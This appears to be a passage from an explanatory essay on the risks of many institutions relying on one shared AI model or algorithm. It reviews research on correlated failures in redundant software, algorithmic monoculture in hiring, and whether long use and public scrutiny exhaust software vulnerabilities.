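- In the "bad patches" pattern, something about the letters raises every hospital's chance of failure to 10.9% on about one day in eleven. On other days, no hospital fails.
- In the "rare collapse" pattern, every hospital fails on about one day in a thousand. On other days, each fails independently with a chance of 0.9%.

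| | Independent | Bad patches | Rare collapse | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 99.5 |
| Average hospitals a day without relief staff | almost 0 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Daily chance of at least one failure | 99.996% | 9.2% | 99.99% | 1% |
| Daily chance that all 1,000 fail | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 1% |

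With relief staff for 50 hospitals, the bad patches leave over five times as many hospitals without help as the rare collapse does. If the ministry had relief staff for 200, it could cover all of the about 109 hospitals that bad patches disable at a time, but a collapse would still leave 800 without help.

In finance, the default rate and correlation among interchangeable borrowers do not determine the distribution of losses. Fontana and colleagues describe mathematically every distribution compatible with a given rate and correlation, and use the range to measure how wrong a bank could be if it assumed just one of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to AI models. For three or more models, individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the co-failure rate, which is the share of cases on which every model fails. In one test,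 all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 2% predicted from their correlations.

Chen uses a simple model to explain how this can happen. Some cases, a share π, defeat every model. On the rest, each model fails independently with probability α. The co-failure rate of m models is then

π + (1 − π)α^m

As m grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving π. If one letter in a thousand defeats every model, adding more models cannot bring the co-failure rate below one in a thousand.

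Rare shared failures are also hard to find in past data. In the rare-collapse pattern, a year has a 69% chance of passing without a collapse. Anyone who studied the records from such a year would probably conclude that the hospitals fail independently and a little less than 1% of the time. Wunderer notes that a common way of estimating correlation from default histories underestimates it on average, especially when the histories are short. Treating borrowers with different default risks as alike lowers the estimates further.

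### Why separately built systems fail together

Even if every hospital had a model from a different company, ρ might not be close to zero. A similar problem arises in redundant software, where several teams write programs for the same job and the system takes a majority vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why developing the programs separately is not enough to make their failures as independent as engineers had hoped.

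They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it, so it measures how hard the input is. If two teams work separately, their programs amount to two independent draws from this population, and the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will receive gives the chance that both fail on a random one:

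E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of difficulty across inputs, is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

For example, suppose that θ = 0.1 for 10% of letters and no program fails on the rest. A random program then fails on 1% of letters. Two programs both fail on 0.1 × 0.1² of letters, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the one in 10,000 expected if failures were independent. Var(θ) is 0.0009, which accounts for nine-tenths of the joint failures. If one program fails, the letter must be one of the hard ones, so the other program has a 10% chance of failing instead of 1%. The correlation is about 0.09, close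 to that of the bad patches.

The error from assuming that programs fail independently grows with each program added. With three programs, all fail on one letter in 10,000, compared with one in a million if they failed independently. With five, all fail on one letter in a million, compared with one in ten billion if they failed independently.

Even programs that rarely fail can often fail together if their failures are concentrated on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs defeat only a tenth of programs. A single program fails on about one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed differences in difficulty, the vote needs seventeen programs to be as reliable.

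Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programs would fail on some input, one chosen at random has a 60% chance of failing, but a majority vote of three has about a 65% chance. That chance rises towards 100% as more programs vote.

These results are averages over the programs that teams might write, and a particular pair may never fail together. But Eckhardt and Lee thought that inputs were unlikely to be equally difficult in most applications. The same pattern has since appeared in AI-written software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports 429 test cases on which at least two of 48 programs failed, when independence predicted about 115.

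Hospitals don't all read the same letter, so whether their models fail together depends on the day's conditions as well as the input. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model by Hughes that uses operating conditions instead of inputs. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful, and the other pump is more likely to fail too. Similarly, a new letter template introduced on a Monday could make separately built models in every hospital more likely to fail that day.

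Littlewood also questions whether use and repair will remove shared faults. If common faults differ in kind from other faults, making each system more reliable might leave shared failures almost untouched, and they would make up a growing fraction of the failures that remain. Engineers often assume instead that this fraction is fixed, so that shared failures become rarer as the individual systems improve. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

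### Making the systems deliberately different

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager makes them use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard under method A may then be easy under method B. If θA and θB are the two measures of difficulty, the chance that both programs fail is

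E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. With a negative covariance, the pair would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method has trouble with 10% of letters and fails on a tenth of those. If both have trouble with the same letters, both fail on one letter in 1,000, as before. If they share half of their hard letters, both fail on one in 2,000. If they share a tenth, they fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent. If they share none, they never fail together, and the covariance is −0.0001.

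It is difficult to know in advance that inputs that are hard for one method will tend to be easy for another. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found one positive and one negative correlation in two sets of experimental data, but the negative case was rather contrived. Even without a negative covariance, a pair that needs only one working program will do better with two methods than with one, provided the methods are equally reliable on average and their hard inputs are not exactly the same.

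A different method can also be too unreliable to help. Suppose method B fails on one letter in five, whatever the letter, so its failures are unrelated to A's. An A program and a B program will still both fail on one letter in 500, twice as often as two A programs. Different methods are also less certain to help in a majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues note that three programs made by different but equally reliable methods can do worse than three made by one method.

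### One well-tested model or several

A health ministry worried about shared failures could divide the hospitals among several models, but each model would then have a shorter record. The author's own calculation, below, compares the two effects.

Suppose one model has been used N times without a failure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/N on its failure rate. If k models had shared those uses equally, each would have a record of only N/k uses, and its upper bound would be 3k/N. With a billion uses and twenty models, the bound for each model would be 60 in a billion instead of 3 in a billion. But if the models had no faults in common, one model's failure could affect at most 1/k of the hospitals, or 50 instead of 1,000.

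The looser bound matters more to a hospital than to the ministry. If all k records show no failures, the N uses together still put an upper bound of about 3/N on the average failure rate across the models. The ministry has as much assurance as before about the total number of failures, but a hospital that depends on one of the models has much less assurance about that model. Splitting also gives up the faster repair that a shared model allows.

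Whether the smaller losses are worth this depends on how harm grows. Suppose that when a model fails, it fails in every hospital that uses it, and that the harm from m hospitals failing at once is proportional to m^a. Let r be how many times as likely each separate model is to fail as the single shared one. There are k models, and each failure does 1/k^a as much harm. If two models rarely fail on the same day, splitting multiplies expected harm by

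r × k^(1 − a)

Splitting therefore reduces expected harm only if r is less than k^(a − 1). There are three useful cases:

- **Harm adds up (a = 1).** Splitting helps only if the separate models are more reliable than the shared one. If they are equally reliable, it makes no difference.
- **Harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals (a = 2).** Splitting helps unless each separate model is at least k times as likely to fail. This is also the ratio between the upper bounds, so it allows for the worst that the shorter records leave open.
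- **One failure is as bad as a thousand (a = 0).** Sharing is better unless each separate model is less than 1/k as likely to fail.

With one shared model and a 1% daily chance of failure, an average of 9.5 hospitals a day go without help from the relief staff. With twenty equally reliable models, each used by 50 hospitals, the average falls to 0.9, because the staff can cope whenever only one model fails. Splitting still leaves fewer hospitals without help than the shared model does, as long as each of the twenty has a daily chance of failure below about 3.5%. At 3.5%, however, the average number of hospitals whose model fails rises from 10 a day to 35, so the ministry would be accepting many more small problems to avoid a few national ones. If each of the twenty models had a 20% chance of failure, about 150 hospitals a day would go without help.

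All of this assumes the separate models have different faults. If the twenty products are built on one base model that has a 0.5% daily chance of failing everywhere, that fault alone leaves an average of nearly five hospitals a day without help, however many products there are. The ministry would then have twenty short records and much less protection than it expected.

Suppliers could recover some of the benefits of pooling by sharing failure reports and testing their models on the same cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If all twenty suppliers correct their models using the same list of difficult letters, each model should get better, but they may all remain weak on letters missing from the list.

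## When many institutions decide with the same algorithm

In the hospital example, sharing a model did extra harm only on days when the model failed. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when it works exactly as intended. They studied hiring, as has most later work on the question.

### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor, who sells the same one to everybody. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than the firms' own, but it still contains mistakes. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest person still available on its ranking.

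Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ways of describing an imperfect list is the Mallows model, which starts from the true order and divides a list's probability by a fixed number φ for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. A higher φ means a more accurate list. If φ is 2 for the firms' own lists, the correct order has a probability of 8/21 and the exact reverse 1/21, and the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. Let φ be 2.15 for the vendor's list, which puts the best candidate first 59% of the time. The model then gives these average values for a firm's hire:

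| | Other firm uses its own list | Other firm uses the vendor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own list | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the vendor's list | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm does better with the vendor's list, whatever the other firm does. So both firms buy it and get 61.7 each, although they would have got 62.1 each if both had kept their own lists. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

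The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the vendor's list, the best candidate is not hired whenever they are last on it, which happens 12.9% of the time. If the firms use separate lists, the second firm judges the two remaining candidates independently, so the best candidate is not hired only if both firms pass them over, which happens 11.6% of the time.

In this example, the vendor's list is always as accurate as promised, and the losses occur without any malfunction or unusual event. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that this may make the losses hard to notice.

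They prove that for any accuracy of the firms' own lists, some more accurate shared list will produce this trap, provided that two conditions hold:

1. When two independent and equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the first person on a list is worth more, on average, than the second person on the same list. This is equivalent to saying that the firm that chooses second would rather have a fresh list than share an equally accurate one.
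2. The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate list.

The Mallows model always meets both conditions. With three candidates, lists made by adding random Gaussian (bell-shaped) or Laplace noise to each candidate's true value also meet them. But with 15 candidates and Laplace noise, the second firm can be better off sharing. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing an equally accurate list makes no difference to the second firm.

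The losses are also small. In the three-candidate example the firms lose less than 1%, and both would gain from sharing the vendor's list if it put the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples include a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 with three firms, and one of about 4% with two. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) looks for the worst case in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems "to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". According to Hedden and Raghavan, the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses its own method, and the gap can be much smaller outside contrived cases. But no such limit holds for every market, because if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces, a shared list can turn the firms' combined gain into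 a loss.

### Who goes without a job

The average quality of hires doesn't show what happens to people whom every firm rejects. Hedden and Raghavan cite the case of Kyle Behm from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Behm was rejected from job after job and eventually learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

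Creel and Hellman (2022) call it systemic exclusion when every decision-maker in a field rejects the same person. They argue, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* reports, that exclusion on this scale is unfair to the people excluded even if the algorithm is accurate overall. They object to it even when those people have no race, gender or other social group in common.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* supports the objection with Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are points that people must pass to reach later opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is harder to get around. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, warriors enjoy all the good things in a society, and a single contest at sixteen decides who becomes a warrior. Fishkin thinks that this would be too narrow a route to a good life even if every child had the same training. The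 flaws of a test also matter more when it is the only one, because a talented fighter whose skills it doesn't measure has no other way to qualify.

In a later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the view that an arrangement is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it. People whom a shared CV screen always excludes could reasonably reject the screen if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion instead of shifting it to others. Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening. An applicant whom one firm screens out might then reach a human reader at another, even if both use the same algorithm.

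Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting a job is what matters, and that passing a screen is often worth little without one. They also argue that people who fail a screen still had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs began the season with a chance of winning. They accept that reaching a human may give applicants some confidence or interview practice.

If exclusion means ending up without a job, sharing an algorithm may not change the number of people excluded. When 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023) make this point against earlier work on exclusion in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. Hedden and Raghavan show the same result with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and C goes without a job in the two that put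 C last. With two algorithms there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C goes without a job in 12 of them, which is also one in three.

This count treats every ranking as equally likely, as if we knew nothing about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some social group at the bottom, sharing one is certain to shut out a whole group, while using several might not. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one cannot shut out a whole group, but using several could, because a person can come second on every list and get nothing. Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic. Behm's experience looks most like the case of a biased algorithm, though it concerns one person rather than a whole group.

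They also consider whether monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year. It would if the algorithm never changed its ranking, but a sensible algorithm would update the ranking to reflect new qualifications and recent work. Different algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B gets no job, and still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

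Sharing an algorithm may still help people who face discrimination, because Hedden and Raghavan expect bias to be easier to find in one algorithm than in many. An auditor can examine the single ranking that a shared algorithm produces, whereas with many algorithms, who gets a job depends on all of their rankings and on the order in which the firms hire, so a group's poor results may have no single identifiable cause. Like the trust claim, this argument assumes that somebody compares results across many applicants, since one rejected person cannot see the pattern, and that the vendor then corrects the bias.

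### Who gains from sharing

Sharing an algorithm changes which people go without jobs, but not how many. In Peng and Garg's model, each applicant has a true value, and firms see a score equal to that value plus random noise. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score, while under polyculture, each firm sees a score with its own noise. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the jobs. Because every applicant has more chances of a lucky score under polyculture, the cutoff is higher.

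The table applies their formulas to a market with 25 firms and half as many jobs as applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the noise from −0.5 to 0.5.

| Applicant's true value | Chance of a job, shared score | Chance of a job, separate scores | Chance of first-choice job, shared score | Chance of first-choice job, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
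| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 44% |

With a shared score, an applicant with a value of 0.6 has a good chance of getting the job they most want but a 40% chance of getting no job at all. Separate scores make it nearly certain that they get some job, but probably not their favourite. A cautious applicant might prefer separate scores, and a bolder one a shared score. The weaker applicant, with a value of 0.3, clearly does better with a shared score, because one lucky error is enough to get an offer from every firm.

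Firms do better with separate scores, since almost all of their hires come from the top half. As the number of firms grows, their hires approach the best possible, however noisy each firm's scores are, provided very large errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later paper in which Peng and Garg prove that, if large errors are common enough, hiring with separate scores becomes no better than picking at random as the number of firms grows.

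In this model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets their first choice, because a person with one offer has an offer from every firm. Applicants' preferences are random in the model. In simulations where applicants tended to want the same jobs, fewer got their first choice, but applicants still did better on average under monoculture.

Applying to more firms improves a person's chance of a job only under polyculture. This benefit can favour people with more money. Peng and Garg note that US students who sent 15 or more college applications through a common system in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Polyculture also loses some of its advantage for firms when some applicants send more applications than others, because someone who applies to more firms can be hired ahead of a better applicant.

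### Effort and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan examine the worry that monoculture gives applicants too little control and the opposite worry that it gives them too much. The first worry arises because a person rejected by one firm can normally improve their application before trying another, but loses that chance if the second firm uses the first firm's score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good shared algorithm would respond to new skills and qualifications. They add that some of the control polyculture offers is undesirable, such as the advantage it gives people who can afford more applications.

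The other worry is that a single algorithm gives applicants too much incentive to raise their scores without becoming better candidates. With many algorithms, a trick may work on only one, while real improvement should help with all of them. But an applicant might still find it worthwhile to learn how one firm's algorithm works in order to get hired there. A shared score that averaged many algorithms would also make such tricks less effective. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that control gives no general reason to prefer one algorithm or many.

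### Many judgements or one

Hedden and Raghavan take the argument from information more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan's second firm does better with a fresh list because the list contains new information, and Peng and Garg's 25 firms have 25 separate estimates of each person. Hedden and Raghavan concede that polyculture is better if the shared algorithm is only as good as each of the separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one.

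But a shared algorithm can combine many estimates. The same simulations included an ensemble, which averaged all the separate estimates into one score that every firm used. The ensemble did best, with polyculture close behind and the ordinary shared algorithm further back. The ensemble uses all the estimates in every decision, whereas under polyculture each firm uses only its own.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles will always be practical. One algorithm might use a personality test and another might analyse applicants' social media, and a vendor may not find it worthwhile to pay for both. An ensemble that reproduced the varied judgements of human recruiters would have to ask all of them about every applicant, which would defeat the purpose of automation. An ensemble also reduces only the errors that its parts don't share. If every part scores people with a foreign accent too low,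 the ensemble will too, and so will every firm that uses it.

The same problem weakens the case for polyculture, which is strongest when errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan point out that human recruiters share biases, such as a preference for attractive candidates, and that algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

They find the argument from exploration perhaps the most compelling. A recruitment platform learns about the people it recommends. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past someone's profile, the platform may stop showing it and never discover its mistake. This limits what heavy use can reveal, because even a billion more recommendations would provide no evidence about people the platform never recommends.

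To study this, Hedden and Raghavan imagine a long series of people who choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may abandon it for good. Under monoculture everyone sees the same record, so one unlucky start can mislead them all. Under polyculture several groups each keep their own record. Someone who later combined the records would usually identify the better option unless every group had abandoned it. If each group had a 20% chance of abandoning it, all three of three groups would do so only 0.8% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to miss the better option.

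Hiring forces some exploration because two firms can't employ the same person, so most firms must go further down the list. Polyculture still did better than monoculture in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. An ensemble made much better hires than either and was about as good as polyculture at revealing who the best candidates were. Large platforms also reduce the problem in practice by deliberately showing some results that look less promising.

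### When there is no fixed number of places

The strongest replies to the exclusion objection depend on scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under polyculture. They dismiss this case because it assumes that polyculture creates jobs. A similar assumption can be reasonable in medicine, because diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

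For example, suppose that two hospitals each read scans from the same 1,000 people with cancer and 10,000 without it, and a doctor investigates if either hospital reports cancer. Each hospital's model misses 10% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If both use the same model and it repeats its answers, they miss 100 cancers. If they use different models with unrelated errors, they miss ten, but false alarms rise from 500 to 975. Peng and Garg's reply doesn't apply here because the number of people excluded from treatment is no longer fixed.

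A small gain in accuracy is also much less useful here than in hiring, where a slightly better vendor's list removed the three-candidate trap. In the scan example, a shared model that missed only 2% of cancers would still leave 20 undetected after both readings, twice as many as the two separate models. The difference would be smaller if some cancers were hard for every model to detect, which Eckhardt and Lee's work on software suggests is likely.

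None of this matters for patients whose scans are read only once, because correlation doesn't change the average number of failures. Medicine can also involve fixed quotas. If a hospital has 50 urgent appointments and uses a model to rank 200 patients, 150 will have to wait, and the model again affects only which ones.

Some stages of hiring have no quota. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied a vendor whose models recommended everyone above a set score. They found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions failed the screen for all ten, more than chance would predict. Even if the number of jobs stayed the same, more people were never considered by a recruiter.

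### Making models that fail separately

Cohen and colleagues study decisions of this kind, in which a person needs only one of several models to be right. They ask whether a developer with one dataset can produce several models that are each accurate and rarely all wrong about the same case. That depends on whether the errors come from the data or from random choices during training.

If the failures come from the data, extra models may not help. Suppose the rare disease in the earlier example affects one patient in 1,000. A training set of 1,000 patients then has a 37% chance of including none who have it, and every model trained on that set may fail on such patients. The developer needs about 4,600 patients to cut that chance to 1%, and about 6,900 to cut it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires a dataset larger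 by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/γ). A hospital that buys a second model trained on the same records may therefore gain no protection for patients with the disease.

If errors come from random choices during training, repeating the training can help a great deal. Cohen and colleagues prove this for training methods that are replicable, which means that if the random choices stay the same, the method will usually produce the same model from two different samples of data. Let ρ be the chance that it doesn't, and let q be the chance that a single model gets a particular case wrong, where q is below one half. If the developer trains k models on one dataset with fresh random choices each time, the chance that all of them get the case wrong is at most

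(2q + √ρ)^k

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developer might have drawn. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of those datasets, all three of three models fail together at most 0.8% of the time, and all five of five models at most 0.03%.

A method whose results barely depend on the data can still produce varied models, because most of the variation must come from random choices, which the developer can make again for each model.

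Replicable methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues usually recommend dividing the data and training each model on a separate part. Two models, each trained on half of a fixed dataset, can both be wrong on the same case less often than a single model trained on all of it is wrong, although each is less accurate alone. This follows from an earlier proof by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2024), which covers yes-or-no decisions for which a perfect rule exists. Cohen and colleagues leave models built on a shared base model to future work.

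## Do heavily used programs run out of flaws?

The case for sharing one model depends partly on people finding and fixing its flaws faster than its developer adds new ones. AI models are too new for anyone to have studied this over decades, but operating systems and web browsers are old enough. Researchers have followed the flaws in one operating system for 22 years, and in 2026 an AI model searched more than a thousand widely used programs and found many flaws that people had missed.

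The best-known version of the idea is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He made it in a 1997 essay, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, and called it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. (Some articles, such as The Hacker News' *Open Source Vulnerabilities* (2022), credit the law to Torvalds.) Raymond was explaining why Linux worked so well when volunteers around the world were writing it in public. With enough testers and fellow developers, he thought, somebody would soon identify almost any problem, and the fix would be obvious to someone.

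But people find a program's faults in different ways. Ordinary users come across the faults that everyday inputs trigger, and they usually notice if the program crashes. People who can read its source code can also work out why it crashed and suggest a repair, although most people with access to the code never read it. Skilled searchers look for faults triggered by inputs that no ordinary user would send. A program can therefore have a billion users and publicly available code but hardly any skilled searchers.

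Most research on the question counts vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can use to crash a system, break into it or steal data. They are a hard test of Linus's law because they cause obvious failures in normal use less often than ordinary bugs do.

### Do the reports dry up?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs in 2004 that programs were running out of vulnerabilities. Suppose a release contains N of them, nobody adds more, and people are equally likely to find any of them next. The rate of discovery should then fall exponentially:

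rate = N × b × e^(−bt)

Here t is the time since release and b measures how quickly people find each vulnerability. Rescorla compared this pattern with vulnerability reports from a public database for four operating systems. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0 showed no convincing decline in the rate of discovery. Red Hat 6.2 did show a decline, but other factors could have explained it. Rescorla concluded only that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

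This matters because publishing a vulnerability has a cost even when a fix comes with it. Attackers learn about the flaw too, and many owners are slow to install the fix. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and C_priv the extra cost if attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret. Let p_r be the chance that an attacker would have found it independently. Rescorla showed that publishing lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

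p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, publishing a vulnerability does more good than harm only if the chance that an attacker would otherwise find it is above 80%. When a program has an almost endless supply of vulnerabilities, that chance is tiny, so publishing one does more harm than good.

Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in 2006 with better data in *Milk or Wine*. His database did not reliably record when each vulnerability first appeared, so they searched old source code by hand for the dates. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if reports of new vulnerabilities didn't decline even there, they probably wouldn't decline in other systems either.

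Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD for 7.5 years, starting with the version of May 1998. People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, 87 of which were already in the May 1998 version. Ozment and Schechter studied these 87 separately so that vulnerabilities introduced with new features would not hide the trend. Reports of the older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Of the seven statistical models they tried, only one fitted acceptably. It estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 40.

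Progress was slow, however. It took 2.6 years to find half of the old vulnerabilities on the list. The true median time to discovery must be at least that long, because the list omits any that nobody had found yet.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of the Firefox browser. They concluded that both programs had become more secure with age, although developers were not necessarily writing more secure new code. Vulnerabilities lasted less time on average in Firefox than in OpenBSD, perhaps because Firefox has many more developers and releases several test versions. But Firefox also had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities for its size.

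Debian, a large collection of free software that includes Linux, showed the opposite trend. In *M-STAR* (2018), Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues counted 10,747 vulnerabilities there between 2001 and 2016. The yearly total rose, and so did the average number per affected package, which suggests that Debian's growth was not the only cause. In a single release followed from May 2013 to November 2017, the quarterly count was still rising at the end. Their later article, *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), again found no clear evidence that fixing bugs in popular software reduces the rate at which people find new ones.

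### How hard people were looking

These results may not conflict, because the number of reports depends on the amount of searching as well as on the number of flaws left. Roughly,

reports a day = flaws remaining × searches a day × chance that one search finds a given flaw

The fall in OpenBSD's vulnerability reports from 58 to 28 could mean that it had fewer flaws, that fewer people were searching or that the remaining flaws were harder to find. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that the reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. The rise in Debian's reports is equally ambiguous, since more people were looking for security flaws by 2016 than in 2001.

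PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, shows how much this can matter. Reports of vulnerabilities in version 5 had settled at about four a quarter by the time Debian's developers began testing version 7, then rose to about ten. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that 78 of the 93 vulnerabilities in version 7 were also in version 5. They suggest that the new version attracted searchers, who then found old flaws. If so, the earlier low rate had made version 5 look safer than it was.

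Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found a similar connection in the Mozilla project, which produces Firefox, and in the web server Apache Tomcat. The number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. We can't tell from this whether more contributors led to more fixes or more flaws drew in more contributors, but the correlation is another reason not to treat a count of fixes as a count of flaws.

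One way to avoid this problem is to search every version equally hard. *Dismal Code* describes a study that ran the same automatic checker on every version of the projects in Maven, a large library of Java software. Across projects, the number of security defects neither rose nor fell significantly. But an automatic checker detects only certain kinds of mistake, so the result is weak evidence about subtler flaws.

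The OpenBSD studies are fairly good evidence that a careful team can make old code safer over many years. They cannot show how many flaws a more skilled searcher would have found in the same code.

### Why the last flaws are so hard to find

Even if people search equally hard every year, the returns diminish, as they did in Littlewood and Strigini's test data. Brady, Anderson and Ball argued in *Murphy's Law, the Fitness of Evolving Species, and the Limits of Software Reliability* (1999) that this happens quickly in large systems. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a fault causes a failure λ times an hour, on average, until testers see it happen and repair it. The chance that the fault survives t hours of testing is e^(−λt), so the average number of failures an hour that it still causes is

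λ × e^(−λt)

Common faults add little to a program's expected failure rate after testing because testers have almost certainly removed them, and very rare faults add little because they hardly ever cause a failure. After testing for time t, the faults that add most are those with a failure rate of λ = 1/t. After 10,000 hours of testing, these are the faults that cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours, and finding them takes roughly another 10,000 hours of testing.

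Suppose a program has 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 1 to 10 hours, another 100 that each cause one every 10 to 100 hours, and so on up to once every billion hours. Each time the total testing time grows tenfold, testers find about 100 more faults. Between the 10th hour and the 100th, they find about one an hour. Between the 10,000th and the 100,000th, they find about one every 900 hours. The rate of discovery has fallen a thousandfold, but about 400 of the original 900 faults remain.

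Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, found that about a third of the faults in IBM's software were so rare that a customer would have to run the program for an average of about 5,000 years to meet any particular one. A small minority of faults caused most of customers' failures. Since a repair can introduce a new fault, Adams thought that most customers were better off not installing fixes for the rarest faults in advance.

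This partly supports the trust claim. Heavy use removes the faults that most users would otherwise meet. Even a fault that would cause one failure every 5,000 years on a single machine causes about two a year across 10,000 machines. The remaining faults are unlikely to affect anyone who uses the program in the usual way.

However, an attacker who knows about a flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years may be able to trigger it at any time by supplying the right input. Software companies try to find such flaws first by offering outsiders payments, called bug bounties, for reporting them.

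*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 bounty programmes. Individual researchers found it hard to keep discovering flaws in the same product, so they tended to move on to newly launched programmes. A company that wanted more reports did better to attract new people than to rely on the same ones. This partly supports Raymond, since more eyes do help, but they help because different people notice different things.

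In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues looked at how often two people independently reported the same flaw in Firefox or in Chromium, the browser Google Chrome is based on. They used this to estimate how hard each flaw was to find, and concluded that finding and patching flaws did make attackers' work harder, a more encouraging result than Rescorla's data had suggested. They also found that outsiders, the companies' own security teams and attackers tended to find different kinds of flaw.

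### A more skilled searcher

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Rather than release it to the public, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners used the model to search software that billions of people depend on. If long use and inspection by many people had removed nearly all the serious flaws, the model should have found very few.

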